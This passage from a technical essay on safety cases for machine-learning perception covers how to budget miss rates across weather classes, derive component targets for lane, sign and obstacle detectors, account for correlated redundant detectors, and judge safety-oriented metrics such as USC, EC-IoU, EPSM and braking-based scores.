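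The 30% and the 1% measure different things. A detector that found 99% of obstacles, but only once they were too close for the train to stop, would prevent few collisions. A target for missed obstacles therefore also needs a distance or a time.

Road traffic has better statistics but similar disagreements. A German ethics commission accepts automated driving only if it causes less harm than human driving, a criterion known as positive risk balance. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic try to quantify this criterion. Germany had one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. They assume that people will expect machines to be 10 to 100 times safer than that, and they allow perception errors to cause between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk. The limit for fatal perception errors is then between one per 5 billion and one per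 250 billion kilometres. They call these factors ad hoc and ask for research and public debate on them.

Reaching a target may also not be enough. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, recommend arguing as well that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This matters most when the target is lenient. For example, a warning system that often fails to warn may still be better than none, so its target can be low, but the developers should still improve it further if they easily can.

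### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A limit per hour and a limit per demand become comparable only when someone states how often demands arise:

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands every 24 hours, where a demand is an obstacle or a degraded camera image. At that rate, a 1% probability of failure on demand would mean one failure every 1,200 hours on average. Under their own limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the system could fail on only about 1.2 demands in a million. The two targets for obstacle detection differ by a factor of more than 8,000. They would agree if a demand arose once every 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The targets are for different trains, and the 1% figure may already reflect how rare obstacles are, but a safety case that uses either number has to include the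 assumed demand rate.

The team must also decide which missed detections count toward the target. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats a missed car as hazardous only if it lies inside a defined region of interest. The same percentage would measure something different if it also included distant and irrelevant cars.

In both kinds of limit, the randomness comes from which inputs the system meets, because a fixed network always produces the same output for the same image. Pai defines the probability of failure this way, as do Kläs and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues did the same for misclassification.

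### Sharing the total among classes

Suppose the train may miss 1% of obstacles overall, and the team divides its demands by weather. The weighted sum of the classes has to stay within the total, and this allocation uses it up exactly:

| Condition | Share of demands | Allowed miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Rain | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Fog | 5% | 6% | 0.3% |
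| Total | 100% | | 1.0% |

The detector may miss twelve times as many obstacles in fog as in clear weather. This is acceptable if all that matters is how many collisions the railway will have in a year, and it lets the developers put their effort where it prevents the most misses. It is harder to defend to someone who regularly uses a level crossing in a foggy valley, because the low miss rate in clear weather elsewhere doesn't reduce that person's risk.

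The allocation also depends on how often each type of weather occurs. In a month when fog accounts for 20% of demands and clear weather for 65%, the same miss rates for each class give an overall miss rate of 1.8%, even though the detector still meets the limit for every class.

The alternative is to require 1% in each class. The total then stays within 1% whatever the mix of classes, so the team doesn't have to defend its estimate of how often fog occurs. However, the detector has to become six times better in fog, where the team probably has the fewest images. Unlike with an average limit, the team also has to demonstrate this limit separately for every class, so each further subdivision adds work.

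An average limit barely constrains performance on very rare classes. In the data that Herd and colleagues used, a detector could miss all 22 people in fog and use less than a tenth of the misses that a 1% limit allows.

A team can combine the two approaches by keeping the overall limit and adding a ceiling that no class may exceed. With a ceiling of 3% in the train example, fog would contribute 0.15% and the total would fall to 0.85%. If the detector cannot get below 3% in fog, the operator can run the train more slowly there or exclude fog from the ODD. The ceiling is partly an ethical choice about how unevenly to spread a risk, so the safety case should justify it separately from the average.

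The budget needs a separate limit for false positives, because one of the safety goals that Thomas and Conrad list is to avoid unjustified emergency braking. If the budget limited only missed obstacles, the developers could meet every limit in the table by making the detector report obstacles almost everywhere.

### A share for inputs outside every class

The shares in the table add up to 100%, which leaves no room for unforeseen situations. Kläs and colleagues reserve part of the budget for such situations. Their example is a component that detects stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car must not exceed 0.002.

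The car may sometimes leave the conditions its developers had in mind, for example by crossing into France or meeting a redesigned sign. Kläs and colleagues estimate that this applies to 0.0005 of uses. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies outside the intended scope, so they assume the component always fails there. The highest miss rate that it may show inside its scope is then:

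(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

A quarter of the budget is used up before testing starts. The developers can recover some of it if the car detects its own problems during operation. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, and Kläs and colleagues cautiously credit it with catching 30%. The car can also use satellite positioning to detect that it has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that leaving Germany accounts for half of the out-of-scope cases and that the check catches 99% of that half.

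Wrong labels in the test data lower the limit for the measured miss rate further. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, in the worst case each one hides a miss, so the limit drops by 0.001.

| What the calculation includes | Highest measured miss rate | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope inputs | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Out-of-scope inputs and the monitor for misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
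| All of these and the position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The 0.0005 is the least well-supported number here. It comes partly from fleet data and partly from expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues note that statistics alone usually cannot provide it. They also model it as rising over time as signs, vehicles and streets change. Without the position check, a rise to 0.002 would use up the whole budget, and no test result could then meet the target. A safety case that reserves a share in this way should therefore include a date for reviewing that share.

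Kläs and colleagues recommend using general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar inputs but doubt that a safety case can claim a numerical benefit for them, because measuring that benefit would again require a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The effect of the position check on one known cause, however, can be estimated from data and expert opinion.

For the train, the team might reserve 0.1% for unforeseen inputs and count them all as misses. That leaves about 0.9% for the three weather classes, so their limits drop by a tenth, to 0.45%, 1.8% and 5.4%. The same worst-case assumption could cover the remainder class for conditions inside the ODD that nobody has listed.

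### From 10⁻⁸ failures per hour to recall and precision

The lane-marking study by Shahbeigi and colleagues derives metrics for the trained model from a limit for the whole vehicle. In its example, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 metres per second on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. The ML component finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

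| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the chance of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker extrapolates from old markings for at most 0.94 s |
| ML component | The same 0.66 m tolerance applies, with limits on false markings, missed markings and runs of frames without a detection |
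| Trained model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and the average mean squared error below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of all frames that the model gets right, whether or not they contain a marking. The component must go fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. If the camera delivers 100 frames per second, this limit matches the 0.94 seconds, and 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

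#### A sentence template for requirements

A conventional requirement might be that the lane detector outputs lane positions whenever markings are visible. It doesn't specify how often the detector may be wrong, by how much or for how long. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore use a sentence template with a slot for each of these limits. The examples below show how a team could fill it in with the study's figures.

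| Slot | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement holds | On a US highway in sunny weather, |
| Condition | When it applies | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | What the tester measures | the sideways error of the detected markings |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit | shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of frames considered | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
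| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the requirement | with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How certain the requirement is | (left to later work) |

The template extends the one in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into formal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds probabilities to FRET itself. The extended tool could express all 21 requirements that an aviation company supplied for a perception system. One requires the system to detect a runway incursion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99.

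A template like this makes gaps easy to spot because they leave empty slots. However, a filled slot can still contain a wrong number, and several numbers in the lane-marking study fail a check.

#### Does the growth model give 0.027?

Successive frames look alike, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. Shahbeigi and colleagues model this by starting with an error rate *p* per frame and letting it grow by a factor of 1.05. They require the cumulative probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and report that *p* must be less than 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. They leave the full derivation to later work, and the limit on *p* depends on what "cumulative" means.

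| Reading of the model | Highest error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| A single probability grows for 143 frames: *p* × 1.05¹⁴³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All 143 growing error rates multiplied together | 0.027 |
| The same product, with no error rate allowed above 1 | 0.24 |
| No growth: *p*¹⁴³ | 0.86 |

The stated model does not support the limit of 0.027. Only the second reading gives that figure, and it is invalid because the growing error rate stops being a probability. The rate exceeds 1 after about 75 frames and is above 27 by the last frame. Correcting this raises the limit to 0.24, which is far too lenient for a steering function. The first reading is more literal, but it gives a limit that no detector could meet.

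The time unit is also unclear. The limit for perception applies to an hour of driving, but the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ seems to apply to one run of 143 frames. At 100 frames per second, an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. If each run had that probability of failure, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the limit for perception.

For frames without a detection, Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain a limit of 0.798, which follows from multiplying the same probability 94 times without a growth factor. Including the growth factor, as in the calculation that gave 0.027, would lower the limit to about 0.08. At a limit of 0.798, the component could miss almost four frames in five on a road where every frame contains markings, on the assumption that the misses never cluster.

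#### Why does 0.973 become 0.889?

The final requirement is an accuracy of 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors as 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against protective measures elsewhere in the system and results from offline validation, but they quantify neither. To reduce the error rate from 0.111 to 0.027 on their own, the protective measures would have to catch about three quarters of the model's errors. A safety case could make that figure a separate subgoal and test it. Using validation results to relax a target is more worrying, because the target may end up being set to whatever the model achieves.

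The limits for recall and precision do not fit the stricter error rate of 0.027 either, although Shahbeigi and colleagues derive them from it. If every frame contains a marking, a model that only just meets both limits, with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, gets about 9% of frames wrong. That satisfies the accuracy limit of 0.889 but is more than three times the stricter error rate.

#### A squared error in metres

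The last requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected markings to 0.66 metres. The unit must be wrong, because squaring a distance in metres gives square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error (the square root) can be 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the perception requirement allows. If the limit is meant to be 0.66 metres for the square root, the units fit, but a limit on an average still allows large individual errors. For example, half the detections could be off by 0.93 metres if the other half were perfect. The perception requirement limits how long the error can stay above 0.66 metres, so the model's requirement should do the same.

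The approach is still useful, since a reviewer can find these problems only because each requirement is linked to the one it came from. Shahbeigi and colleagues also make an exception to their numerical targets for any inputs that make the model fail every time, because no probability target is suitable for those. Developers must eliminate such failures, and if validation reveals a reproducible one, they must repeat the safety process.

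### A shorter chain from an aircraft

Pai derives a recall target for an aircraft camera system that detects "no entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the crew. An earlier safety assessment had started from the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour and allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the allotment to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. With a miss rate of *p* per image, the probability of this is:

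P(fail) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *pⁱ* · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻*ⁱ*, for *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires *p* to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At *p* = 0.1, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of four.

The formula assumes that the 12 images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that images of one sign taken moments apart are not. He defends using the assumption to set the requirement but not to verify it, and he insists that developers test the finished component on realistic image sequences. They must do so because the network can fail on the same sign in every image. Suppose it detects nine out of ten signs every time they appear but never detects the tenth, perhaps because it is faded. Its recall per image is exactly 0.9, but the system misses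 one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. The safety case therefore needs a target for single images and another for whole sequences, and only test results against the second show whether the system is safe enough.

Pai has not yet included false alarms or confusion between signs, and he notes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### How redundancy relaxes a component's target

A second detector can catch what the first one misses, so each detector can be less reliable than the whole system must be. Gleirscher and colleagues use this to bring camera-based obstacle detection within their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They build modules with two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. A voter takes the output of three modules with different training and software, and stops the train unless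 all three report a clear track.

They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles:

- One module misses 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- With two demands in 24 hours, the rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

On these figures, a single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), far above the limit. The six channels together would fail almost 300 times less often than the limit allows. Each of the six could miss about one obstacle in ten and the train would still comply, whereas a single channel could miss only about one in a million.

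Letting any channel stop the train causes more false alarms. If each channel wrongly reported an obstacle on 1% of clear stretches, independently of the others, the train would brake on nearly 6% of those stretches.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If all six failed on one obstacle in 1,000, such as a grey slab on grey ballast at dusk, those obstacles alone would cause 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, more than 800 times the limit. To meet the limit, all six can fail together on only about one obstacle in a million.

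Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels are independent. They identify the pixels that mattered most to each channel's output and check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. This could reveal channels that work in a similar way, but two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail when contrast is low. A test on a few thousand images also cannot rule out a shared failure that affects one obstacle in a million. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a remedy for random hardware faults, so they rely on a different standard, ANSI/UL 4600, for certification.

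#### Do different detectors fail independently?

The available measurements suggest that they do not. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detection models on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator and counted the misses and false reports that all the models shared. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera detector with a LiDAR detector on 187,544 labelled objects from real roads and recorded which of the two found each object.

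| Comparison | Error or miss rate of each | Shared, if independent | Shared, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, same camera (Nagao and Machida) | About 19% on average | At most 3.4% | 9.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR, all distances (Cao and colleagues) | 53.6% and 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR, within 10 m (Cao and colleagues) | 18.7% and 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

In Nagao and Machida's tests, adding models reduced shared errors less than it would have if the models had erred independently. Five models shared 4.4% of errors, whereas five independent models that were each wrong a fifth of the time would share about 0.03%. Voting cannot correct an error that every model makes. Two versions of YOLO shared 15.5% of errors, while FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, shared 7.1%. These figures come from one simulated town, so they are better evidence that errors overlap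 than of how much they would overlap on a real road.

Gottschalk and colleagues found the same pattern in simple image classification. Even their most diverse networks, which had different architectures and separate training data, made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. They could train networks to make errors that were uncorrelated on average, but the individual networks then performed worse. Giving the networks different simulated sensors worked better, but did not reduce the correlation enough to give the full benefit of independence.

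For two channels with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is:

P(both) = *p*² + ρ · *p* · (1 − *p*)

If each of the freight train's two channels misses 4% of obstacles and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, a module would miss 2.5% of obstacles, compared with 0.16% if the errors were independent. Even a correlation of 0.04 would double the 0.16% rate. The train's channels may well be less alike than two neural networks, since one uses conventional software, but nobody has measured their correlation.

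Using different kinds of sensor probably protects better than using different models, but the figures from Cao and colleagues show that it also has limits. The overlap in missed objects arises partly because distant objects are difficult for both sensors. Within 10 metres, where distance matters less, both detectors still missed the same object almost twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. The overlap also varies with the type of object, with both detectors missing 23% of cars but 46% of bicycles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds causes that better detectors would not remove, such as software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it.

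A team can avoid assuming that two detectors miss objects independently by setting a target for joint misses and measuring them in each problem class. The target for a single detector then depends on how many of its misses the other one catches. For objects within 10 metres in the data from Cao and colleagues, the team would enter the measured joint miss rate of 5.2% in the budget, not the 2.9% obtained by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates.

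## Choosing metrics that bear on the subgoal

A numerical target limits risk only if the metric gets worse when the risk grows. If the subgoal is to find pedestrians in time to stop, recall that counts near and distant pedestrians equally could stay at 95% while the detector gets worse at finding the near ones. The team should therefore check each metric against its subgoal before setting a target.

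### Five tests for a metric

A metric is usable in a safety case if it passes these tests:

- It follows from the subgoal. The team can explain why a bad value would make the subgoal false.
- It moves with the hazard. More dangerous behaviour produces a worse value.
- The team can measure it in each problem class, using labels that the data actually have.
- It has a defensible target, which the team can derive from an accepted risk or a physical limit such as braking distance.
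- It is hard to improve without improving safety.

Few metrics pass all five. Most subgoals need at least two metrics, such as a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, because a developer can improve either one alone just by changing the detector's confidence threshold.

### How common metrics perform

Accuracy is easy to raise without making anyone safer. In the earlier test with 200 stop signs in 1,000 frames, a detector that never reports a sign would be right in 80% of frames. With only 20 signs, it would be right in 98%. Obstacles on a railway are much rarer, so a detector that always reports a clear track would score almost 100%.

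Mean average precision covers both misses and false alarms, but it treats all objects of a type alike. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, note that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises average precision because it does not account for how fast objects are moving. The score also summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, although the car will use only one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, report that surveys have found more than ten ways to calculate it and warn that developers could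 choose the parameters that produce the best number.

Recall within braking distance relates much more directly to the hazard. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If the team counts every frame in which a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, the metric can include detections made at 10 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. A better metric is the share of approaches in which the detector has found the pedestrian by the time the car is 20 metres away. The team can measure this share in each class and adjust the distance to suit. On a slippery road where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to about 36 metres. The team still needs to set a limit on false alarms as well.

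Calibration matters if the rest of the system uses the detector's confidence, for example to slow down when confidence is low, but it is weak evidence of anything else. If 20% of frames contain a stop sign, a model that gives every frame a 20% chance of containing one is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish frames with a sign from frames without one. Calibration also cannot be checked for a pedestrian the detector never reports, because there is no confidence score. Poor calibration can distort comparisons between detectors. Kaul and colleagues applied the same confidence threshold of 0.1 to three differently calibrated detectors and acknowledge that this gave each a different balance between misses and false alarms.

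Neuron coverage has no established target, and it fails most of the other tests too. A developer can raise it with images that may never occur on a road. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) altered traffic-sign images to produce combinations of neuron activity that were missing from their test set. The component missed 98.33% of stop signs in the altered images, compared with 3.33% in the originals. The component may have a serious weakness, or the altered images may no longer have looked much like stop signs. The coverage value is the same either way, so neuron coverage is more useful for finding new test cases than for meeting a target.

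### Two boxes with the same overlap

A more specific flaw of IoU is that it ignores the direction of an error. Suppose a truck is stationary in the car's lane, and there are two predicted boxes for it. Seen from above, the truck and both boxes are 2 metres wide and centred on the car's path. Distances are measured from the front of the car.

| | Real truck | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
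| Near side | 20 m | 19 m | 21 m |
| Far side | 26 m | 25 m | 27 m |
| Area shared with the truck | | 10 m² | 10 m² |
| Area covered together | | 14 m² | 14 m² |
| IoU | | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Error in the centre position | | 1 m | 1 m |
| Part of the truck's near side left uncovered | | None | 20 to 21 m |

Both predictions count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.7. With prediction A, the car might stop a metre earlier than necessary. With prediction B, the path planner treats the nearest metre of the truck as free space, and a car that plans to stop 20.5 metres ahead will hit the truck.

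Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use the same kind of comparison to motivate two measures. The first, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), multiplies two factors:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT (intersection over ground truth) is the share of the real object, as the camera sees it, that the predicted box covers. ADR (average distance ratio) compares the real and predicted boxes by the distances to three points on each: the nearest point and the leftmost and rightmost visible corners.

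ADR = (∏ min(1, *d*real / *d*predicted))^(1/3)

The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which contradicts its own description and would remove the penalty for boxes that are too far away. Prediction A gets the full score of 1. Prediction B covers about 91% of the truck's outline and has a distance ratio of 0.95, so its USC is about 0.86.

USC cannot distinguish between boxes that all meet its conditions, however oversized they are. The second measure, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), therefore keeps the form of IoU but gives more weight to the parts of the real object that are nearest to the car. Each point has the weight

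ω = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

where a larger α increases the emphasis on the near side. With α = 2, prediction A scores 0.74 and prediction B scores 0.68. At a threshold of 0.7, only the safer box now counts as correct.

### Checking a safety score against collisions

USC applies only to objects that the detector has found, so Liao and colleagues combine it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard benchmark score that also reflects misses and false alarms. They average USC over the matched objects of each type and then over the types, which gives mAUSC. The overall metric is:

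NDS-USC = ½ (NDS + mAUSC)

An earlier study by the same researchers compared several scores with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on what it detects and its actions change what happens next. The strength of the correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for mAUSC and 0.925 for NDS-USC. This is the right kind of check because it tests whether the metric changes with the hazard. But the 2026 paper doesn't give the number of detectors or scenarios behind the figures, and if there were only a few detectors, the differences could be due to chance. The USC part alone is also barely better than NDS, so most of the gain comes from combining the two.

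The choice of metric can change a design decision. Liao and colleagues evaluated models on recordings from a German intersection with roadside sensors. Combining roadside lidar with the car's own raised the usual mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, because the combined model tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. A team using only the usual mAP would have greatly overestimated the roadside lidar's value to this car.

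SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving model that includes object detection. Adding EC-IoU to its training, at the strongest weighting, lowered its NDS from 52.4% to 51.5% and its collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%. Choosing between the two models by NDS would have favored the one that collided more often. The test used recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car, so the collision rates are not estimates for real driving.

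When Liao and colleagues proposed an early version of USC in 2022, they acknowledged that a detector could meet its requirement by placing every box just in front of the car, so they recommended using it alongside accuracy metrics. Another weakness is that the requirement applies to one frame at a time. If a box is 1 metre too close in one frame and 3 metres too close in the next, both frames pass, but the tracker may calculate the wrong speed and the car may plan a dangerous path.

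No one has derived what value of NDS-USC is safe enough, either. The closest attempt in the 2026 paper is a linear formula that converts an EC-IoU-based score into collisions per year at an intersection. It assumes a correlation of −0.8 and predicts that roadside sensors would reduce collisions from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. If automated cars had already reduced collisions to 1.44 a year, it would predict none with the sensors. Liao and colleagues call the assumptions strong and present the result as an initial estimate, so a safety case should not use such a formula to set a target.

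### Adding severity and lanes

Covering the near side of an object matters more if the car is about to hit it, and even more if the object is a person. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines factors such as these, including speed, distance and potential damage, in a single score. *EPSM* (environmental perception safety metric; Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the object part of that approach and adds lane detection.

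For each object, EPSM calculates a criticality *c* between 0 and 1, meaning how necessary it is to detect the object. For a vehicle on a collision course, this depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

The criticality is about 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. Other terms deal with near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian counts as fully critical within a radius of about 5 to 6 metres at normal walking speed. The severity *I* comes from statistical models of injuries in real crashes. Multiplying the two gives a weight *w*, and the object score is:

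S = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*)

The factors of 16 and 4 are meant to apply to the two most serious errors, so that many easy detections cannot outweigh one dangerous miss. This works only if the objects are sorted by decreasing weight (the paper specifies increasing order) and correctly detected objects add nothing to the numerator.

In one scenario, a detector never finds a car approaching an intersection from the left. The EPSM object score reflects the growing hazard, falling from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames as the collision gets closer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not reflect it and stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

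The lane score reflects how far ahead and how accurately the component detects the lane, and how fast an oncoming vehicle would hit the car if it strayed. EPSM then combines the two scores so that the worse one dominates:

S_combined = 1 − (((1 − S_object)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

An object score of 0.04 and a lane score of 0.9 give 0.16, whereas a simple average would give 0.47. A last step adjusts the result for interactions between the tasks. For example, missing an object in the next lane is more serious if the car has mistaken that lane for part of its own than if it has located its own lane correctly.

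Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 accident scenarios with 4,995 frames. The mean F1 score for objects was 0.974, but the mean object safety score was 0.697 and the lowest was 0.019. They used statistical sensor models with adjustable errors in place of real detectors, and every scenario contained a collision. The results therefore show how the metric behaves when something goes wrong, but they don't measure the safety of any detector.

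The score is also hard to turn into a target. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to detect a 40-year-old pedestrian in its path but detects nine other objects, each with a criticality of 0.2. The injury model gives about an 80% probability of serious injury, which corresponds to a severity of 0.64. The object score is then about 0.44, which falls in a band that EPSM labels "bad, low probability of minor injuries". These labels can badly understate the danger, so a safety case should not use them as acceptance criteria.

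The injury model also needs the pedestrian's age, which most driving data sets do not include. The object score does not count phantom objects, so needless emergency braking requires a separate metric. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that EPSM cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

### Measuring errors by the braking they demand

Kaul and colleagues avoid an abstract score by using physical units. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. The highest value during the miss is the maximum deceleration rate (MDR). If the object keeps a constant speed, the required braking is:

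*a* = (*v*car − *v*object)² / (2 · (*R* − (*v*car − *v*object) · *t*react))

Here *R* is the distance to the object and *t*react is the reaction time. If a car travelling at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, stopping from there requires braking at 3.8 m/s², given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the car still hasn't detected the vehicle at 15 metres, the required braking rises to 9.1 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can achieve on a dry road. The team can set a defensible target by comparing the required braking with what the car's brakes can do on each surface.

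For phantom objects, the metric is false speed reduction (FSR), which is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. On the nuScenes data, FSR showed differences that simple counts missed. The detector CenterPoint produced about 40,200 phantom cars and AB3DMOT about 36,200, but AB3DMOT's total FSR was 50% higher because its phantoms lasted longer or required harder braking. BEVFusion, which combines a camera with lidar, had a total FSR less than an eighth of CenterPoint's but the highest total MDR of the three, since it missed more cars. A single combined score could easily have hidden this trade-off.

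FSR measures disruption better than danger. It gave a phantom that required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds almost twice the score of one that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, though the second is probably more dangerous for the driver behind. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, far more speed than any car could lose, so the score is not a literal loss of speed.

Both metrics also depend heavily on which objects are counted as possible collisions. The main filter checks only whether a collision is physically possible and ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path. A stricter filter reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it could overlook collisions that occur when a vehicle changes course. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors to investigate and advise against using them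 for certification.

### A metric for a train's horn and brakes

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so its metric can be simpler. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) focuses mainly on how far away the train is when it detects an obstacle. Tagiew rejects a simple miss rate because a late detection can still reduce the harm. He also rejects mAP because it evaluates single images, while an approaching train captures many images of the same obstacle.

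The paper uses the example of a car stuck on the track in front of a train travelling at 130 km/h. The train sounds its horn and starts braking as soon as it detects the car. With constant braking of 1 m/s², it needs 652 metres to stop. The car's driver can hear the horn from up to 350 metres away.

| Distance at detection | Speed at the car | Time between hearing the horn and impact |
|---|---|---|
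| 652 m | 0 km/h | No impact |
| 350 m | 88 km/h | 11.5 s |
| 100 m | 120 km/h | 2.9 s |

These values follow from the paper's braking formula. Detection at 350 metres would not prevent the collision, but the driver might have time to get out. Counting this detection as a failure in the miss rate would score it the same as no detection.

The two axes of the proposed metric are the distance by which the system has detected *X*% of obstacles and the number of false alarms per hour. Braking and sounding the horn can have different limits on both. Tagiew takes a limit of 10⁻⁴ false emergency stops per hour from an earlier German project, and suggests a higher limit of 10⁻² per hour for false soundings of the horn, because a needless horn annoys residents but does not block the line. For emergency braking in the example, the 1% failure probability from the safe.trAIn project could become a requirement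 to detect 99% of obstacles at least 652 metres away.

This metric passes most of the tests, since the distances come from physics and the two axes make it hard to improve one side at the other's expense without anyone noticing. The important choice of *X* remains open. If *X* is 50, the metric shows only the median distance and leaves out how late the other half of the detections are. Tagiew also prioritizes avoiding false stops over early detection, arguing that obstacles are extremely rare. That makes sense for a railway's operation, but a safety case has to set the minimum detection distance first and then show that the false stops are operationally acceptable.

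The proposal includes results only for two hypothetical systems. The distances at which human drivers detect objects could help set targets, but they vary widely. One study that Tagiew cites found a median of 300 metres for a passenger car by day and less than 60 metres at night.

### Metrics for data quality

All these results depend on the test data, which need subgoals and metrics of their own. A common metric is *k*-projection coverage, the share of all combinations of *k* labels that occur in the data. With *k* = 2, the data should include every pair of conditions, such as rain with a tunnel and rain with a bridge.

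Sahu and Carlan measured this coverage for a component that marks railway tracks in camera images. The data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the only weather labels were sun, rain and cloud. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the component's mean IoU fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Coverage had been so high because the labels left out fog. As in the VerticalCAS study, a single example is also enough to cover a combination.

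Sahu and Carlan propose judging new test data by whether it lowers performance, since a good test should reveal defects. Adding artificial snow to traffic-sign images raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.33% to 32.6%, which suggests a real weakness. Used alone, however, this criterion favours making images as bad as possible. Strong random noise reduced the track component's mean IoU to below 5%, but this matters only if a working camera could produce such images. They accept that developers need to check how likely artificial conditions are in practice.

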